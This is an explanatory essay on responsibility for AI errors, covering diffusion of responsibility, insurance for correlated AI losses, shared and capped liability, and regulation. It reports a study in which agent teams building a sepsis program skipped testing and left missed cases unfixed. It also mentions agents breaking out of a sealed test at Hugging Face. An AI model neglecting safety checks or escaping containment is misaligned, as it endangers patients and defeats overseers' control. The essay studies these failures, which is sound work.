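Another objection is that shared approval makes each person feel less responsible, an effect psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then hear another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

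If listeners act independently, these results imply that adding four people to a single listener leaves the victim's chance of getting help about the same. When two people each act 62% of the time, at least one of them acts 86% of the time. When five people each act 31% of the time, the figure is 84%.

Something similar could happen with approvals. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of errors. If two reviewers each relax and catch only 45%, together they still catch about 70%, but with twice the work. If they relax further, or both miss the same errors, they catch fewer than one reviewer would alone. The three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, who each assumed that someone else had checked the citations, seem to have had this problem.

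AI agents can behave similarly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

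Programs built by teams missed more sepsis cases than those built by single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference.

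The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a document setting out the safety requirements.

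Naming someone therefore did help, but the safety lead had both the title and authority over the whole system. Human reviewers, such as the employee with 5,000 outputs to clear, often lack that authority. The result also supports both Amazon's critics and its defenders, because adding reviewers may achieve little, but a single engineer with the power to block a release might make a big difference.

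Applying this to people calls for caution. All five models were Anthropic's, and an AI model judged which behaviours each transcript contained. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. The safety score in the sepsis task also rewards treating more patients regardless of cost, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better decision. But the finding that a clear owner works better than a general duty on everyone fits the intercom experiment well.

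A two-person rule can leave a change with a clear owner. One person proposes the change and is responsible for it. The second is responsible for checking one specific thing, such as whether the change can affect more than 40 accounts, so each has something that they alone must check.

### The cost of slowing people down

Limits slow useful work, and sometimes they cost more than they save. Suppose a second approval costs $50 in labour and delay, one change in 1,000 is seriously harmful, and the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones. The approval is then worthwhile only if a harmful change does more than about $71,000 of damage. That justifies a second approval for changes to Amazon's payment system, where a fault easily exceeds that amount, but not for changes to an internal lunch menu. Amazon reportedly applied its two-reviewer rule to 335 systems for 90 days. This calculation roughly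 supports that policy, but it gives no reason to end the rule after 90 days if the risk remains.

Too many approval requests can also make people less safe. Some programmers tell Claude Code to stop asking for permission because the requests take time, and so lose the important warnings along with the trivial ones. Automatic limits interrupt people less, because a cap on accounts or a block on withdrawals needs nobody's attention until the agent reaches it. People can then be asked to approve only the few actions that are both large and hard to reverse.

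Limits on individuals don't cap total losses. If 1,000 traders, each limited to 40 accounts, all used the same faulty agent, their clients could lose $200 million in a day. Each trader with $300,000 could pay their own share, but an insurer that had covered all 1,000 would owe the full $200 million at once.

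## Covering losses too large for any firm or insurer

An insurer that owes $200 million and has only $7 million is judgment-proof, like the trader. The risk of this depends more on whether the insurer's customers all make errors at once than on how many errors they make.

Suppose the insurer sells a $200,000 policy to each of the 1,000 traders, and each trader has a 2% chance of a claim each year. The fair premium is $4,000 each, or $4 million in total.

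| | The traders' errors are independent | All the errors come from one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $4 million | $4 million |
| Typical year | About 20 claims | No claims |
| Bad year | More than 35 claims ($7 million), less than once in 1,000 years | 1,000 claims ($200 million), about once in 50 years |

An insurer with $7 million can nearly always pay if the errors are independent, but if they all come from one model, the same $7 million covers only 3.5% of the claims in the bad year. Real errors will fall somewhere in between, but even a little correlation can leave the insurer far short. If only a tenth of each trader's risk comes from the shared model, all 1,000 will still claim together about once in 500 years, and the insurer will need $200 million when they do.

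Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, but reinsurance has limits too. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one failed model, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Ordinary software has already failed on this scale. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) notes that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Such losses from AI are still a forecast. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways they could build up, but the incidents it examined mostly involved misinformation.

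### What the leading AI firms can pay

OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic agreed to pay from its own balance sheet, according to CSIS. Anthropic could afford the settlement, so the people it owed were paid. When a company causes more harm than it can pay for, some of the people it owes go unpaid.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites press reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. That is more than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, about $125 billion, but less than the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. A company can't pay victims with its market value, however. Its shares would probably collapse after a disaster, and Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure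 over ten years, most of which it can't cancel.

In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies list every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, but insurers agree with this one. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Some companies have considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries, but these add no outside money unless they buy reinsurance.

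Four kinds of proposal would bring in money from elsewhere.

| | Who pays | When | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Rival AI firms | After the responsible firm's money runs out | Watching rivals |
| Layered cover | An insurer, then the industry, then perhaps taxpayers | In that order, as the loss grows | Care, if firms keep enough of the risk |
| Mutual pool | The members | Through regular contributions and extra charges after large losses | Common safety standards |
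| Government cover | Taxpayers, perhaps using fees from developers | When private money is not enough | Care, if the fees reflect the risk |

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, borrows from the American funds that pay policyholders when an insurer goes bankrupt:

1. A court finds an AI firm liable for a catastrophe.
2. The firm pays until it has nothing left, or until it reaches some other threshold set in advance.
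3. The other leading firms pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is.

If a disaster costs $300 billion and the responsible firm can pay only $100 billion, a rival that must cover 10% of the rest would owe $20 billion for an accident it had no part in. The rival would therefore have a strong reason to find out what its competitors were doing. It would also gain by giving them its best safety tools, whereas a firm that pays only for its own accidents has little reason to do so.

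This seems unfair to careful firms. Friedman answers that safer firms would owe less, but his suggested formula uses computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure the firm's size. A firm that doubled its safety spending would owe the same. The results of outside safety tests would be a better basis, if the tests were hard to game.

Another danger is that firms meeting to discuss safety could collude to raise prices. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Lawmakers could exclude prices from the exemption, but release dates would be harder to decide, because an agreement to delay a dangerous model both improves safety and restricts competition.

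The proposal needn't make the responsible firm more reckless, because a firm that must go bankrupt before anyone helps it has as much to lose as before. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could destroy a firm that was close to a safety breakthrough, or pass its technology to someone worse. He therefore considers having rivals step in before the firm goes bankrupt, with their money as a loan that it must repay.

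None of this matters if courts rarely find AI firms liable. In October 2026, Eastland reported that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A month later, officials on the president's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). More disclosure would help firms monitor each other, but weaker liability would give them less reason to do so.

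### Layered cover for nuclear accidents

American nuclear plants have had a version of shared liability for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant owners bear all the liability for a nuclear accident, and must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the law caps what they owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts:

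1. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million. Cover for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next part of the loss, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
3. If that isn't enough, each owner pays up to 5% more, about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress then decides whether to provide more.

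The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $15.5 billion before the surcharge and about $16.3 billion with it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives $15.35 billion before the surcharge because it counts 94 reactors. Owners needn't pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of the worst accidents might wait more than six years for all the money.

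The first layer has worked well. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But the second layer has never been used, so nobody knows how smoothly owners would pay for another owner's accident.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners never have to pay for harm above it. Public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion, while the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Germany and Japan don't cap operators' liability, but they require only €2.5 billion and ¥120 billion of cover respectively, so removing the cap does not by itself ensure that operators can pay.

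Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends a cap for AI on similar grounds. He would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and require them to insure that liability. Bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays, so victims would get more under a cap set well above the firm's wealth and combined with compulsory insurance. This argument depends on the size of the cap, since a $16 billion cap would mainly protect a company worth $2 trillion. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably reduce AI development without making it more careful. He offers no data for this, and less development might be the right result if the risks outweigh the benefits.

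Trout would also make developers the only ones liable, which avoids lawsuits over who was at fault but leaves deployers with little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

The best evidence for his proposal, and for Friedman's, is how nuclear companies came to monitor each other. Members of the industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. The institute once told a utility's board and the regulator that the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer had ignored warnings, which led to the dismissal of both. AI firms might be less willing to monitor each other, because they compete directly for customers and can use each other's secrets.

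CSIS recommends preparing a layered scheme for AI, but not starting it until there are better data on losses. It cites a sketch by the AI insurer AIUC and its co-authors in which private insurance would pay first, up to about $500 million, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions and then the government. If five firms split a $20 billion fund equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times the maximum charge per nuclear reactor. The largest could probably pay, unless the disaster had also ruined their businesses.

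AI also lacks a clear equivalent of a nuclear accident. Reactors are at known sites and a single agency regulates them, but one faulty AI model could cause small losses at thousands of companies. The law would have to define in advance which failures counted and who decided. Insurers and the drug company Merck spent years disputing whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an "act of war", with about $1.4 billion at stake.

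### Shipowners' clubs

In 1855, British shipowners who couldn't buy enough liability insurance began forming clubs to insure each other. Twelve of these clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. For 2026/27, the shipowner's club pays the first $10 million of a claim and the clubs share the next $90 million, according to Steamship Mutual's *International Group Reinsurances 2026/2027* (2025). Reinsurance covers the rest, up to a total of $3.35 billion, according to figures in the UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25*. If a claim exceeds that total, the clubs can charge their members more.

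These limits matter in practice. Claims over the *Dali*, the container ship that destroyed a Baltimore bridge in 2024, are expected to exceed $2.8 billion (Insurance Business, *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*).

Members have a reason to keep each other safe, and a club can raise a careless owner's fees or refuse to cover them. Losing cover is a serious threat because nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability cover. An AI pool would need a similar gatekeeper, such as a cloud provider that refused to run uninsured agents.

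Afroze proposes separate AI compensation pools for finance, healthcare and employment. Large deployers, such as those using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, would have to join, along with their suppliers. Victims would claim from the pool without proving who was at fault, and the pool would then recover money from any member that had been negligent or broken its rules. This would help people who cannot recover money under either negligence or product liability law, such as patients harmed by an error nobody could reasonably have prevented.

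But a pool can't protect its members against losses that hit all of them at once. If the 1,000 traders insured each other and one model caused each of them to lose $200,000, each would have to pay in $200,000 to get $200,000 back. The shipowners' clubs work because ships rarely sink at the same time. Afroze proposes that the three pools share losses between $50 million and $500 million and buy reinsurance for losses above that. This helps only if the same model hasn't also failed in hospitals and hiring.

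*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. So few companies could not spread a very large loss widely, so the insurer's main value would probably be in preventing losses.

### Charging for harm that nobody could pay for

Governments often pay after disasters, whether or not they promised to. Britain began backing terrorism insurance in 1993 and the United States in 2002, both after attacks had driven insurers away. AIUC and its co-authors warn that the American scheme is a subsidy in practice and may have encouraged risk-taking. Free government cover, like insurance sold to everyone at the same price, doesn't reward firms for reducing their risk.

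In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes charging developers a fee before each large training run. Suppose a new model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The fee would be the expected harm, $100 million. A developer that could show the risk was half as large would pay $50 million. This avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays while it still has the money. Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, with the government adding to the developers' contributions.

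Gabriel Weil's proposal would collect the money later. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of uninsurable harm, the court would add *punitive damages*, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. If the same model has a 2% chance of causing such a warning accident, the damages should be

D = (q × H) / p = (0.00001 × $10 trillion) / 0.02 = $5 billion

where q is the chance of the disaster, H is its harm and p is the chance of the warning accident. A 2% chance of paying $5 billion costs the developer $100 million on average, the same as Trout's fee. But a developer with only $1 billion would again be judgment-proof unless it had insurance, and if the disaster came without a warning, nobody would collect anything.

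Both proposals require estimating q. The right damages are $500 million if q is one in a million and $50 billion if it is one in 10,000, and a jury would have great difficulty telling these two probabilities apart. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face could be a warning of this kind, since it did little lasting damage but showed that the agents could escape a sealed test. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agents' safety guardrails, so expert witnesses could disagree about whether the incident revealed a grave danger or a badly built test.

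Trout objects that such damages would be unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional, and that firms facing unpredictable awards might decide good lawyers are a better investment than safety. He would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, who would be paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Under certain assumptions, people then earn the most by being honest if they expect most others to be honest too. The method can reveal what experts believe about a disaster that has never happened, but those beliefs may still be wrong.

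### Asking permission first

Some harms can't be compensated. Even a company with unlimited money couldn't compensate the dead, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts or government. Common Dreams argues that only regulation beforehand can work for these harms, through licences, independent tests and the power to stop a project.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared making people pay for harm after an accident with making them follow safety rules beforehand. He identified four factors in choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

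The first factor favours liability when the people doing something understand it better than the regulator does. AI developers know far more than regulators about their own models, and Friedman points out that a rule based on model size may soon miss smaller models that are just as dangerous. But developers, like regulators, have no experience of catastrophes. Trout also suspects that the firms that most underestimate the risks are the most likely to win the race.

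Inability to pay favours rules. A sole trader reaches that point at $300,000 and a leading AI company perhaps at hundreds of billions.

The case for rules is also stronger when those who cause harm may never be sued. Victims of AI errors may not know whom to sue, and a pandemic that someone designed with AI could be hard to trace to any particular model.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check careful people too. Licensing everyone who runs an AI agent would be far too expensive, but licensing the few companies that train the most capable models would cost much less for each disaster it might prevent.

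Shavell concluded that it is often best to use both liability and regulation, and this seems right for AI. Liability suits most uses, such as booking agents and chatbots. The case for requiring permission before release is strongest for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, especially if people can download it, because the company can't take it back.

Developers currently make this decision mostly by themselves, as Anthropic did when it withheld its Mythos model from general release. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, agrees that leaving AI entirely alone is unlikely to work. But in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he opposes a licensing body like the one for medicines. He argues that AI's risks are too varied for one agency, that companies and anti-AI groups would put political pressure on it, and that it would concentrate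 too much power. He would prefer private organisations to do much of the checking.

Requiring a licence only for models that could cause a disaster would meet some of these objections. If testing a model causes a delay that costs society $1 billion, the testing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. For a trading agent that could lose at most $10 million, the same reduction in risk is worth only $10,000. The regulator would still have to judge which models could cause a disaster, but that is easier than estimating the chance that one will. For example, testers can check whether a model is able to break into a power company's computers, even though nobody can say how likely it is to do so.
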